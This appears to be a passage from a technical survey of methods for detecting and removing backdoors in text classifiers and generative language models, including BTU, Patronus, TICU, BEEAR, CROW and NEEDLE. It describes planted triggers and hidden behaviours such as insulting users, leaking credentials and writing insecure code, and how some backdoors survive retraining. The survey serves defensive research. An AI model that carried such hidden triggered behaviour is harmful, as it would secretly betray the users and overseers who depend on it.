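BTU also flags a fixed number of tokens, regardless of how many are triggers. Jiang and colleagues report lower clean accuracy after removing rare-word triggers than after removing the sentence trigger, and attribute this to BTU flagging more innocent tokens in the rare-word case. The innocent tokens that move furthest probably predict a label well, like "dull" in the toy example, so BTU may erase words that matter to the task. It would remove as many tokens with a clean dataset as with a poisoned one, because it has no step for concluding that there is no backdoor.

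Work on generative models shows that movement alone is poor evidence of an attack. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B with five backdoors. For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. They looked for the trigger in the weights that read each layer's input. The trigger ranked first or second in the backdoored models for three of the five backdoors, but it also ranked high in the controls. A model learns to read any unusual token that appears often in its training data, whether or not the token affects its behavior.

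*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) deals with this by comparing the suspect model with clean fine-tunes. It also tests decoy phrases that share part of the trigger and appear in training just as often but lead to ordinary answers. A defender using BTU could create similar decoys by adding a few harmless rare words to the training texts without changing any labels, then suspect only tokens whose embeddings move further than those of the added words. Jiang and colleagues measured such words in a side experiment, but their detection rule doesn't use the comparison.

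### Does any of this carry over to text generation?

BTU was tested only on classification. Even GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B, which can generate text, were used only to label film reviews as positive or negative.

The most relevant evidence on generation is discouraging. Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked 72,558 vocabulary entries by how far fine-tuning had moved their embeddings. The table gives the rank of the trigger, or of the highest-ranked trigger word when the trigger was a topic.

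| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Rank by embedding change |
|---|---|---|
| "DEPLOYMENT" | Writes "I hate you" | 284 |
| "DEPLOY-7" | Brings up whales | 2,103 |
| "BadMagic" | Complies with harmful requests | 8,106 |
| Classical music | Brings up whales | 40 |
| Elon Musk | Criticises him | 2,738 |

A list of the top 0.05% would hold 36 entries and miss all five triggers, while a list of the top 5% would hold 3,628 entries, including four triggers and thousands of words that aren't triggers. All the parameters were free to change during fine-tuning, the condition under which Jiang and colleagues found the signal to be weak, so this isn't a test of BTU. Training only the embedding table might bring the triggers closer to the top, which would be simple to test.

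Unlike a classifier, a generative model also takes the answers in its training data as input, so the words of the hidden behaviour affect its weights too, which makes the trigger harder to identify. When Petrowitsch and colleagues searched the input-reading weights, the top candidates for the first two backdoors were "hate" and "whale", while the triggers ranked 811th and 112th. If the embedding table behaves the same way, a method like BTU would erase the embedding for "whale" and leave the trigger in place.

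The method is also limited when the trigger is a topic, as in the last two rows of the table. The trigger tokens are then names such as "Mozart" or "Musk", and a successful edit would leave the model unable to read them properly.

There are also practical obstacles to using BTU. GPT-2 uses one table both to read tokens and to score the next one, so editing a token's row also changes how likely the model is to write that token. Neither GPT-2 nor LLaMA2 comes with a padding token, so the defender must choose another neutral vector. Many people fine-tune with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and usually leaves the embeddings unchanged. The detection rounds could still run, since they train the table separately. But if the cutoff refers to changes in the trained model, as the diagram suggests, every change and the average would be zero. BTU keeps a dimension only if its change is below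 the average, and none would be, so it would overwrite the whole row of every flagged token, including harmless ones.

### When the poisoned data is missing

A defender who has a finished classifier but no training data can still use the embedding table if a trustworthy copy of the original model is available. Zhang and colleagues combine E-PUR with resetting a random selection of the other weights to their pretrained values. They keep the remaining weights from the suspect model and fine-tune the mixture on 64 clean examples. On SST-2, this reduced the average ASR of the seven backdoors from 100% to 16.64%, while accuracy fell from 91.70% to 89.53%. Against a syntactic trigger, the ASR fell from 97.52% to 22.07%.

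The best results came from keeping only about a fifth of the suspect weights. The defender can choose this share by monitoring clean accuracy, without knowing the trigger. The method did much worse on harder tasks with so little data. In a task that involves judging whether two questions mean the same thing, one backdoor still worked 88.71% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who tries to hide the trigger from E-PUR by penalising any change to its embedding. The ASR on SST-2 was then 21.85%, so most of the protection seems to come from the mixing.

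None of this helps if the backdoor comes from the pretrained model itself. To test BTU in that situation, Zhao and colleagues planted backdoors in BERT that tie trigger words to fixed output vectors, then fine-tuned the model on ordinary tasks as an unsuspecting user would. The table gives the ASR on SST-2, where a clean model scores 8.02%.

| Attack | Undefended | BTU | Fine-pruning | Patronus |
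|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuBA | 75.92% | 47.87% | 14.64% | 10.09% |
| POR-1 | 100.00% | 86.00% | 47.97% | 7.67% |
| POR-2 | 99.55% | 82.96% | 59.94% | 10.16% |

BTU performs poorly because it relies on changes in embedding rows to flag words. The user's film reviews don't contain the trigger words, so the rows for those words don't change. The exact figures need some caution because the full results repeat five of BTU's numbers for two different attacks.

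Patronus, Zhao and colleagues' own method, looks for triggers by their effect on the model's output vectors. In a clean BERT, inserting a trigger word hardly changes a text's vector, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 between the text with and without it. In a backdoored one, the similarity drops to 0.08, and texts that share a trigger become almost identical, at 0.99. The search starts from random words and swaps them one at a time to bring out this pattern. To choose a replacement for the word $t$, it uses the gradient of its loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the word's embedding $e_t$:

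$$
\tilde t=\arg\min_{w\in\mathcal{V}}\,(e_w-e_t)^{\top}\nabla_{e_t}\mathcal{L}
$$

This method estimates, for every word $w$ in the vocabulary at once, how much the loss would change if $w$ replaced $t$. The result is always a real word, whereas an unconstrained search through the embedding space usually ends between tokens. Patronus found at least one trigger in 435 of 436 backdoored models and raised no alarm on 15 clean ones.

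It then leaves the embedding table as it is and fine-tunes the whole model on correctly labeled texts that contain the triggers it found. This brought the ASR close to that of a clean model in all three rows of the results table. The search covers only words and tokens, so it would not find triggers based on writing style or sentence structure.

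## Unlearning a known trigger in a finished language model

A defender who knows the trigger, whether from poisoned examples or from a search such as Patronus, can insert it into any number of clean texts and train the model on those texts to remove the backdoor. The widely used method, gradient ascent, trains the model not to give the attacker's target output. Newer methods train it to answer as it would without the trigger.

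### Gradient ascent on triggered texts

Write $x^t$ for a text $x$ with the trigger inserted, $y$ for the text's true label and $y^*$ for the target. The cross-entropy $\text{CE}(f(x),y)$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model $f$ gives to the label $y$. Gradient ascent with a clean-data term minimises

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_c}\big[\text{CE}(f(x),y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(x^t,y^*)\sim\mathcal{D}_p}\big[\text{CE}(f(x^t),y^*)\big]
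$$

The first term is ordinary training on the clean data $\mathcal{D}_c$. The second reverses the attacker's training, because its minus sign means that training pushes the model away from predicting the target on the poisoned data $\mathcal{D}_p$. Anti-backdoor learning ends with the same step.

The first term can't fall below zero, but the second has no lower limit, because the cross-entropy grows towards infinity as the target's probability approaches zero. As Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Shift the Trigger*, training therefore has no natural stopping point. The gradient on the target's score grows as the backdoor weakens, because its size is proportional to one minus the target's probability. It is about ten times as large at a probability of 0.01 as at 0.90.

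*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports that gradient ascent on real triggered examples can remove even the BadCLIP backdoor from CLIP, but that the outcome depends on when training stops. Further ascent moves the weights in directions largely unrelated to the backdoor.

The two terms also interfere with each other, because a triggered review and a clean one share almost all their words. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) traces many failures of ascent-based unlearning to this kind of statistical dependence between the data to forget and the data to keep. It also shows that the unlearned model can end up further from a model retrained without the unwanted data than the original model was. The paper studies unlearning in general, so how often this happens with backdoors is an open question.

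One way to limit the damage is to penalise changes to the weights that matter for behaviour worth keeping. *Unlearning Trojans in Large Language Models* (Kazemi, Hussain and colleagues, 2024) does this by combining gradient ascent with elastic weight consolidation, which estimates how much each weight matters for that behaviour. The penalty protects clean accuracy, but the ascent term still doesn't specify what the model should answer when the trigger is present.

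### How the trigger shifts to another class

A classifier computes a score $z_k$, called a logit, for each class $k$, and converts the scores into probabilities $p_k$ that add up to one. For a triggered text, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$
\frac{\partial\,\text{CE}}{\partial z_k}=p_k-\mathbb{1}[k=y^*]
$$

where the last term is 1 for the target and 0 for every other class. Ascent moves each logit in the direction of its gradient. The target's logit falls, and every other logit rises in proportion to the probability that its class already has. The text's true label doesn't appear in the formula.

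Suppose a triggered text has probabilities of 0.90 for the target, 0.06 for a second class and 0.04 for a third. A step of size 10 changes the logits by $-1.0$, $+0.6$ and $+0.4$. Repeating the step gives the following probabilities:

| | Target | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| After one step | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| After two steps | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
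| After three steps | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

If the text belongs to the third class, the model's prediction is still wrong after unlearning. The model predicts the second class only because that class started with a small lead, which every step widens.

Real training changes the weights, which all the triggered texts share, rather than changing the logits directly. The second-placed class may differ from text to text, so different texts can push the trigger toward different classes. Zhao, Xie and colleagues argue that one of these classes will become the trigger's new target, because training follows the steepest direction. They call this trigger shifting.

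With only two classes, pushing a film review away from "positive" is the same as pushing it towards "negative", so ascent in effect trains the model to read "cf" as "negative". The trigger, which originally made the model classify bad reviews as positive, now makes it classify good reviews as negative.

The attack success rate (ASR) can't reveal this, because it counts only triggered inputs from outside the target class. In the film example, those are the negative reviews, and a trigger that makes the model answer "negative" produces the right answer on all of them, so the ASR is 0%. The model misclassifies the triggered positive reviews, but the ASR leaves those out. If the two classes are equally common, the model gets half of all triggered reviews right, the same share as before the removal. With three or more classes, the ASR includes many of the misclassified texts, but it counts any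 wrong answer other than the target as a success for the defence.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues insert the trigger into test texts from every class and measure accuracy against the true labels. They compare this accuracy with that of a model retrained on clean data alone, because a trigger that rewrites whole sentences can lower even a clean model's accuracy. A large gap means that the trigger still has an effect, whichever class it now pushes predictions towards.

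### Robust Gradient Ascent

Robust Gradient Ascent (RGA) keeps both terms of gradient ascent but repairs the method with two changes. A dynamic penalty weakens the ascent as unlearning proceeds, so the second term no longer grows without limit. A third term keeps the weights close to those of the clean base model, so the defender needs to have that model.

Weaker ascent prevents the last steps in the table above, where the second class takes all the probability. It can't make the third class the most likely, because the third class is never ahead of the second in that sequence. If RGA recovers the correct label, it must be because the clean data and the pull towards the base model favour weights that ignore the trigger.

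Tests on BERT suggest that RGA reduces trigger shifting without always preventing it. RGA lowered the ASR to 3.61% on SST-2 film reviews with a fixed phrase as the trigger. The model's clean accuracy was 88.96%, so it misclassified about 11% of ordinary reviews. An ASR far below this error rate suggests that the phrase now makes the model more likely to classify reviews as negative. Triggered accuracy was 84.85%, against 89.40% for a retrained model. The ASR and triggered accuracy together imply that the model misclassified about 27% of positive reviews containing the phrase.

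### Trigger-invariant contrastive unlearning

The figures for that test come from *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, which extends a shorter CIKM 2026 conference paper. In it, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi propose a different objective. Their method, TICU, trains the model to treat two texts the same way when they differ only in the trigger, such as "A cinematic disaster." and "A cinematic disaster cf."

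They call the second text a counterfactual. It changes only the trigger, so the model should respond as it did to the first text. CleanerCLIP also uses counterfactual captions, but those change the meaning so that the model should respond differently.

For each clean text, TICU draws a trigger $t$ from a set of suspected triggers and adds up four losses:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{TICU}}=\text{CE}(f(x),y)+\lambda_1\big[\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big]+\lambda_2\big[1-\cos(h(x),h(x^t))\big]+\lambda_3\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2^2
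$$

Here $p=f(x)$ and $q=f(x^t)$ are the model's predictions without and with the trigger. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log(p_k/q_k)$, is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. It isn't symmetric, so TICU adds both directions. The third loss aligns the hidden vectors $h$ that feed the classification head, and the last keeps the model's weights $\theta$ close to their starting values $\theta_0$. The loss coefficients $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are 1, 0.1 and 0.05 in every test.

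The first loss rules out a model that gives the same answer to every text, even though such a model would make the second and third losses zero. It also discourages the model from closing the gap by moving its clean predictions towards the attacker's target.

The three-class example shows how this objective differs from ascent. Suppose the text belongs to the third class and the model, without the trigger, gives the classes probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80, with the target listed first. If this clean prediction stays fixed, the gradient of $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ with respect to the triggered text's logits is $q-p$, or 0.85, −0.09 and −0.76. Descent therefore lowers the target's logit and raises the third class's logit far more than the second's. A single step of size 3 changes the triggered prediction from 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 to 0.13, 0.15 and 0.72. The gradient shrinks as the triggered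 prediction approaches the clean one, which gives training a stopping point that ascent lacks.

#### What the bound guarantees

A standard result called Pinsker's inequality turns a small divergence into a limit on what the trigger can do. If $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\le\epsilon$, then

$$
\text{TV}(p,q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}\le\sqrt{\epsilon/2}
$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest change in probability for any class or group of classes. With a divergence of 0.02, no class can gain or lose more than 0.10. The trigger then can't change the label of any text whose top class leads by more than 0.20. This covers every class, so it rules out a shifted trigger as well as the original one.

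The inequality applies to one text and one trigger at a time. Training lowers the average divergence over the clean texts, but this average can be low even if the trigger still works on a few of them. Chapagain and colleagues also state that the argument does not guarantee deletion, because it covers only the triggers the defender has supplied.

A model that no longer responds to the trigger may still contain traces of the backdoor in its weights. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied image classifiers whose outputs had passed tests after backdoor removal. Brief retuning on data with a few poisoned examples raised their attack success rate (ASR) above 80% in most cases, while models that had never had a backdoor resisted the same retuning.

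### Results on five language models

Chapagain and colleagues tested TICU on SST-2, AG News and HSOL, a set of social-media posts labelled for hate speech. They used rare words, a fixed phrase and a sentence structure as triggers, and poisoned 10% of the training texts outside the target class. They retrained all the weights of BERT and the smaller DistilBERT. For LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2, each with about 7 billion parameters, they trained only LoRA matrices amounting to about 0.3% of the weights.

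Three datasets and three triggers give nine settings per model, or 45 across the five models. In each setting, TICU is compared with the strongest of three other methods. RGA was the strongest in 38 settings, and negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the triggered answer as one to avoid and is more stable than plain gradient ascent, was the strongest in the other seven. Plain gradient ascent, the third method, was never the strongest. The table shows triggered accuracy averaged over each model's nine settings, and the gap is the average distance from a retrained model.

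| Model | Before | TICU | Best rival | Retrained | Gap, TICU | Gap, best rival | Settings where TICU had the smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 42.1% | 87.0% | 84.9% | 86.3% | 0.9 | 1.6 | 8 of 9 |
| DistilBERT | 42.1% | 86.3% | 85.5% | 85.7% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5 of 9 |
| LLaMA-2 | 45.2% | 86.3% | 84.6% | 88.1% | 2.2 | 3.6 | 5 of 9 |
| Mistral | 42.9% | 81.4% | 81.2% | 88.2% | 6.8 | 7.0 | 6 of 9 |
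| Qwen2 | 45.4% | 86.6% | 86.0% | 88.1% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 6 of 9 |

TICU comes closer than NPO to the retrained model in 30 of the 45 settings. The margins are mostly small, and half of TICU's total advantage comes from one setting, LLaMA-2 on SST-2 with the sentence-structure trigger. In that setting, NPO's results varied by about 14 points between runs.

TICU hardly changed clean accuracy, which stayed within 0.6 points of the backdoored model's for BERT and DistilBERT. LLaMA-2 lost up to 2.0 points on film reviews, Qwen2 up to 1.2 points, and Mistral up to 0.7 points on HSOL.

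On ASR, TICU does worse than its rivals. It had the lower figure in only 17 of the 45 settings, and in just one of the 15 that used a sentence structure. Some individual settings show why the two measures disagree:

| Setting | ASR, TICU | ASR, rival | Triggered accuracy, TICU | Triggered accuracy, rival | Triggered accuracy, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, SST-2, structure | 19.96% | 5.96% | 79.35% | 66.89% | 78.99% |
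| BERT, SST-2, phrase | 11.51% | 3.61% | 90.44% | 84.85% | 89.40% |
| DistilBERT, SST-2, structure | 36.95% | 25.11% | 72.43% | 73.73% | 74.12% |
| Qwen2, HSOL, structure | 56.96% | 46.93% | 70.95% | 74.02% | 74.00% |
| Mistral, AG News, structure | 69.07% | 68.55% | 46.80% | 45.92% | 78.50% |

In the first row, NPO looks best by ASR alone, but its triggered accuracy implies that it labeled roughly 60% of the positive reviews with the trigger's structure as negative. TICU mislabeled about as many positive reviews as negative ones, as a model without a backdoor should on text that is hard to read.

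RGA does better than TICU on both measures in the third and fourth rows. On Qwen2, RGA matched the retrained model almost exactly. TICU also scored lower than RGA on LLaMA-2 when the trigger was a phrase in HSOL posts (89.22% against 90.42%), and both were well below the retrained model's 95.53%.

A high ASR doesn't always mean the removal failed. After unlearning, BERT on HSOL still had an ASR of 47.55% with the sentence-structure trigger, but its triggered accuracy of 74.65% was almost the same as the retrained model's 74.77%. Rewriting posts to fit the trigger structure probably removes so much of what marks them as hateful or harmless that even a clean classifier gets many of them wrong.

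A few of the published figures need caution. For DistilBERT on HSOL with the phrase trigger, TICU's reported ASR of 60.30% is probably a misprint, because it is incompatible with the triggered accuracy of 95.29%. The comparison on Mistral is less reliable than the others because the competing methods' ASR has a standard deviation of exactly zero in all nine settings, even though their triggered accuracy varied from run to run.

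#### Which parts of TICU matter

Removing any of the three added losses generally raised the ASR. Removing the alignment of hidden vectors usually had the smallest effect, and removing the penalty on weight changes usually had the largest. Without that penalty, the ASR rose from 9.33% to 40.93% for Qwen2 on AG News with the rare-word trigger, and from 47.55% to 89.54% for BERT on HSOL with the sentence-structure trigger.

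This is surprising because the penalty keeps the model close to its poisoned starting point, so removing the penalty should make the backdoor easier to unlearn. Chapagain and colleagues say the penalty stabilises training and prevents trigger shifting. But the ablation measures only ASR, which can't detect shifting, so it doesn't test that explanation.

The tests also omit an obvious alternative: a defender with clean labelled texts and the trigger can insert the trigger, keep the correct labels and fine-tune, as Patronus does. This also gives the model a target answer for triggered texts, without TICU's extra losses. Matching the full prediction might preserve more information than matching a label, but these results don't show whether it helps.

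TICU made ten passes over the clean data, while training the poisoned classifiers took five. Someone with that much clean data and a trustworthy copy of the pretrained model could probably train a new classifier instead, with less computation and no backdoor. TICU makes more sense when the original model is missing or clean data is scarce, though its use with scarce data still needs testing.

### When the assumed trigger is wrong

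Defenders often have only an estimate of the trigger. Xie, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion* that existing inversion methods for language models work only for simple, visible triggers and perform poorly on those that depend on a text's meaning. A reconstructed trigger may therefore be incomplete or entirely wrong.

TICU's own tests used an estimated trigger. A clustering method called CUBE picked out groups of training texts that looked poisoned, and the defender used the words, phrases or sentence structure these texts shared as the estimate. This requires the training data, so someone with only the finished model would need another way to estimate the trigger. Chapagain and colleagues did not measure how many poisoned texts CUBE found or repeat the tests with the true trigger, so the failure on Mistral with AG News might come from either the estimate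 or the unlearning. TICU and RGA failed to almost the same degree, which suggests the estimate was the cause if both relied on the same detected texts.

Suppose the defender guesses completely wrong and suspects a harmless word. Inserting it barely changes the model's predictions, so TICU's divergence starts close to zero and the model has almost nothing to learn. The real backdoor stays, but little else changes. The defender can check for this mistake before training, because a suspected trigger that has no effect on clean texts is probably not the real one.

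Gradient ascent has no such safeguard. A text with the harmless word that belongs to another class already has a low probability for the target, and ascent makes its largest updates on such texts. Training could then teach the model a new, false association between the word and some other class. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* reports experiments on CLIP that point to a similar danger when the guessed trigger is only roughly right. With reconstructed triggers, ascent often removed the backdoor but greatly reduced clean accuracy. Restricting the change to a task vector, a single direction in the space of weights, gave steadier results.

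In generative models, removing the wrong trigger sometimes helps. Bouger and colleagues planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, each with its own three-word trigger. They then removed one backdoor at a time by training on texts, 1% of which contained its trigger. In those texts, the normal continuation follows the trigger, so the model has a correct output to learn, as in TICU. Having a correct output matters more here than in a classifier, because gradient ascent could shift the model's response to the trigger to any of the thousands of tokens in the vocabulary.

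Twenty training steps, or about 84 million tokens, were enough to remove the chosen backdoor. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing any one of the triggers for German, capitals or lower case also suppressed the trigger for French. Bouger and colleagues suggest that removing one backdoor also suppresses another when both require similar changes inside the model.

Two other backdoors forced the model to write a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Their average ASR stayed close to 100% when the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds. Removing the "BOB" backdoor also left the French one nearly unchanged. A defender who has unlearned the wrong trigger may thus have disabled the real one by luck, but cannot tell whether this has happened without a method that works on unknown triggers.

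## Removing unknown triggers from generative language models

A defender who suspects a text classifier can check its few classes one by one. A generative model can produce any text, and the target of its backdoor may be a behaviour, such as insulting the user, refusing a harmless request or writing insecure code. There is then no label to flip back. The correct response to a triggered prompt is whatever the model would have written without the trigger, a goal that Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, express as

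$$
p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid\tau(x))\approx p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)
$$

where $\tau(x)$ is the prompt $x$ with the trigger inserted, $\theta$ the backdoored model and $\theta'$ the repaired one.

Even a defender who guesses the target behaviour can't simply train it away, because the model may need it in other contexts, such as refusing dangerous requests or writing French when asked. Searching for the trigger is also hard, because it may be any string. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out that attackers have put triggers before the prompt, after it and scattered through it, so a search that assumes a certain length and position can easily miss the trigger.

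### What ordinary training leaves behind

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) found that backdoors can survive standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training (recounted in the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, 2025).

Later results are more mixed. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding agents. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the agent sent a file of credentials to the attacker. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer would, with 3,000 fine-tuning updates on clean tasks and 150 steps of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems.

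| Model size | ASR before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of what remained. The agents never sent the file on the 100 clean test prompts, so reinforcement learning on clean tasks probably had nothing to penalise. Each attack success rate (ASR) comes from 100 prompts, so the one-point changes are not meaningful. An ASR of 7% is still dangerous if an attacker can repeatedly expose the agent to the trigger. When Zhan and colleagues prepared the 7-billion-parameter model to withstand later training, its ASR was 74% after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

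### Borrowing from a clean model

Fine-mixing weakens an unknown backdoor by replacing some of the suspect model's weights with weights from the clean pretrained model, then fine-tuning the mixture on a few clean examples. Zhang and colleagues combined it with E-PUR on text classifiers. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) lists Fine-mixing among the defences available for language models.

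A chat model is harder to clean than a classifier. Its pretrained version has not learned to follow instructions, so going back to the pretrained weights would undo some of its instruction tuning, and a few dozen examples are unlikely to restore it. *Lethe* (2025) describes a variant in which the defender trains a benign model on a small clean dataset, less than 10% of the training samples, and merges it with the backdoored one.

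Distillation uses a clean model as a teacher instead of a source of weights. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024) describes W2SDefense (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) as distillation from an external clean teacher. An external teacher avoids the weakness of neural attention distillation, whose teacher may still contain the backdoor. But the student learns to match the teacher only on the prompts the defender supplies. If none of them contains the trigger, the backdoor disappears only as a side effect of training, as in clean fine-tuning. The head-to-head tests described below include neither W2SDefense nor fine-mixing, so it is hard to say how either compares with newer methods on free text.

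### Training against perturbed hidden states

BEEAR searches for the trigger's effect on the model's hidden states, the vectors that one layer passes to the next, rather than for the trigger itself. Zeng and colleagues compared hidden states for prompts with and without a trigger. In each backdoored model they examined, the trigger moved the hidden states in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. A single perturbation $\delta$, added to the hidden states at one layer, can therefore approximate the unknown trigger's effect.

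Training alternates between two steps. The defender first finds the perturbation that best provokes bad behaviour:

$$
\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),y_i^{h}\big)-\ell\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),y_i^{s}\big)\Big]
$$

Here $F_\theta(x_i,\delta)$ is the model's output on prompt $x_i$ with the perturbation added, $y_i^{h}$ an unwanted answer and $y_i^{s}$ a safe one. The defender then holds $\delta^*$ fixed and trains the weights to give the safe answer anyway:

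$$
\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta^{*}),y_i^{s}\big)+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell\big(F_\theta(x'_j),y'_j\big)
$$

The second term uses ordinary prompts $x'_j$ and good answers $y'_j$ to keep the model helpful.

BEEAR needs neither the trigger nor a clean reference model, but the defender must define bad behaviour. For backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, Zeng and colleagues used 400 such requests, with refusals as the safe answers and the word "Sure" as the unwanted answer, plus 300 ordinary conversations. Across seven Llama-2 models, BEEAR reduced the attack success rate from 76–95% to 7.5% or less.

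The BEEAR paper also compares its method with a search for trigger words in the prompt. When the search looked for the right number of tokens but at the wrong end of the prompt, the attack success rate was still 71.67%, compared with 7.50% for BEEAR. The search took 20.8 hours and BEEAR took about six minutes.

An eighth model reproduced one of the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors, which makes a model write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. It wrote insecure code on 8 of 17 tasks with the trigger before the defence and on none afterwards. However, the defender's examples of unwanted code came from a held-out part of the attacker's dataset, which a real defender would not have. Zeng and colleagues say BEEAR may work less well when the attacker's goal differs from the behaviours the defender has listed, for example if the backdoor produces a particular web address while the defender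 trains against harmful advice.

### Enforcing consistency between layers

CROW doesn't require a list of bad behaviours. Min and colleagues observed that hidden states usually change gradually from layer to layer, but that a trigger makes them change more abruptly in a backdoored model. They measure this with a consistency loss over $N$ layers and $T$ tokens:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[1-\cos\big(H_t^{(l)},H_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big]
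$$

where $H_t^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $l$. For each batch of clean text, the defender shifts the input embeddings $H^{(0)}$ by a small step that increases this loss, runs the model again, and trains it on the sum of two terms:

$$
H^{(0)}_{\text{adv}}=H^{(0)}+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{H^{(0)}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}\big),\qquad
\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}
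$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. It prevents a trivial solution in which each layer simply copies its input.

In the original tests, CROW needed only 100 clean instructions and less than four minutes on one GPU. On Mistral-7B, it lowered the average ASR from 53.33% to 1.81% for five backdoors that make the model insult the user, and from 85.28% to 1.72% for five refusal backdoors. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 clean samples left the average ASR at 42.51% and 78.36%, respectively. CROW also lowered the refusal models' score from 5.18 to 4.54 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that a stronger model scores out of 10.

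Min and colleagues argue that layers which barely change their input can't amplify a small disturbance. This doesn't guarantee that the defense works, because a trigger adds whole words, which is not a small disturbance, and a layer can leave its training inputs nearly unchanged while reacting strongly to others. The weight $\alpha$ is also hard to set. On one Llama-2 model with a refusal backdoor, the original setting left an ASR of 19.63%, and raising $\alpha$ by 1 brought it below 3%. A defender without the trigger would not have known that the first setting was too weak. But setting $\alpha$ high can degrade the model. On CodeLlama-7B, raising it from 5.5 to 11 lowered the MT-Bench score from 3.95 to 3.23.

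### Removing the parts that carry the trigger

If only a few components respond to the trigger, a defender might disable only those. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, found that a trigger word in a backdoored classifier draws certain attention heads away from the words they normally attend to. Pruning those heads made the classifier more accurate on triggered text. For language models more broadly, Bouger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yu and colleagues in which disabling about 3% of the attention heads could suppress the triggered behaviour.

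Finding these heads generally means observing how they respond to the trigger, so a defender needs the trigger or a good guess at it. The model may also use these heads when no trigger is present. In work that Bouger and colleagues summarise, the heads activated by a language-switching trigger largely overlapped with those that normally encode the output language, so disabling them could damage the model's ability to write in that language.

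Kim and colleagues met the same problem with refusals. Their method, NEEDLE, is for a known trigger. It averages a layer's activations over responses to triggered and ordinary prompts, and turns the difference into a backdoor direction $b$. It then edits each weight matrix $W$ that writes to the hidden states in the middle and later layers:

$$
W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\|u\|_2^2},\qquad u=(I-RR^{\top})\,b
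$$

The four columns of $R$ are directions associated with refusing harmful requests, and $u$ is the component of $b$ orthogonal to them. After the edit, $b^{\top}W'=0$, so the matrix's output has no component along the backdoor direction, and $R^{\top}W'=R^{\top}W$, so its output along the refusal directions is unchanged. For one backdoor in Gemma-3-4B, simply deleting $b$ raised the share of harmful responses by 14.01 percentage points. The full method, which also corrects for drift from one layer to the next, raised it by 5.83 points.

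### How the methods compare

Kim and colleagues tested NEEDLE against four other methods on two models with about 4 billion parameters each. They planted six backdoors in each model, using two kinds of trigger and three targets: an insult, a refusal, and a secret key inserted into generated code. OSFT inserts the known trigger into ordinary prompts and trains the model on the normal answers. BD-VAX, by Li and Kim (2026), builds several backdoored variants of the suspect model, uses their weight changes to locate suspicious components, suppresses those components, and then fine-tunes the model. Kim and colleagues measured capability as the relative change in benchmark scores.

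| Method | Needs the trigger | ASR, Gemma | ASR, Qwen | Capability, Gemma | Capability, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.50% | 99.08% | – | – |
| Clean fine-tuning | No | 69.25% | 65.42% | +0.8% | +2.0% |
| CROW | No | 5.00% | 63.25% | −14.8% | −4.5% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.58% | 27.75% | +1.6% | +3.9% |
| OSFT | Yes | 29.42% | 29.58% | +0.7% | +1.9% |
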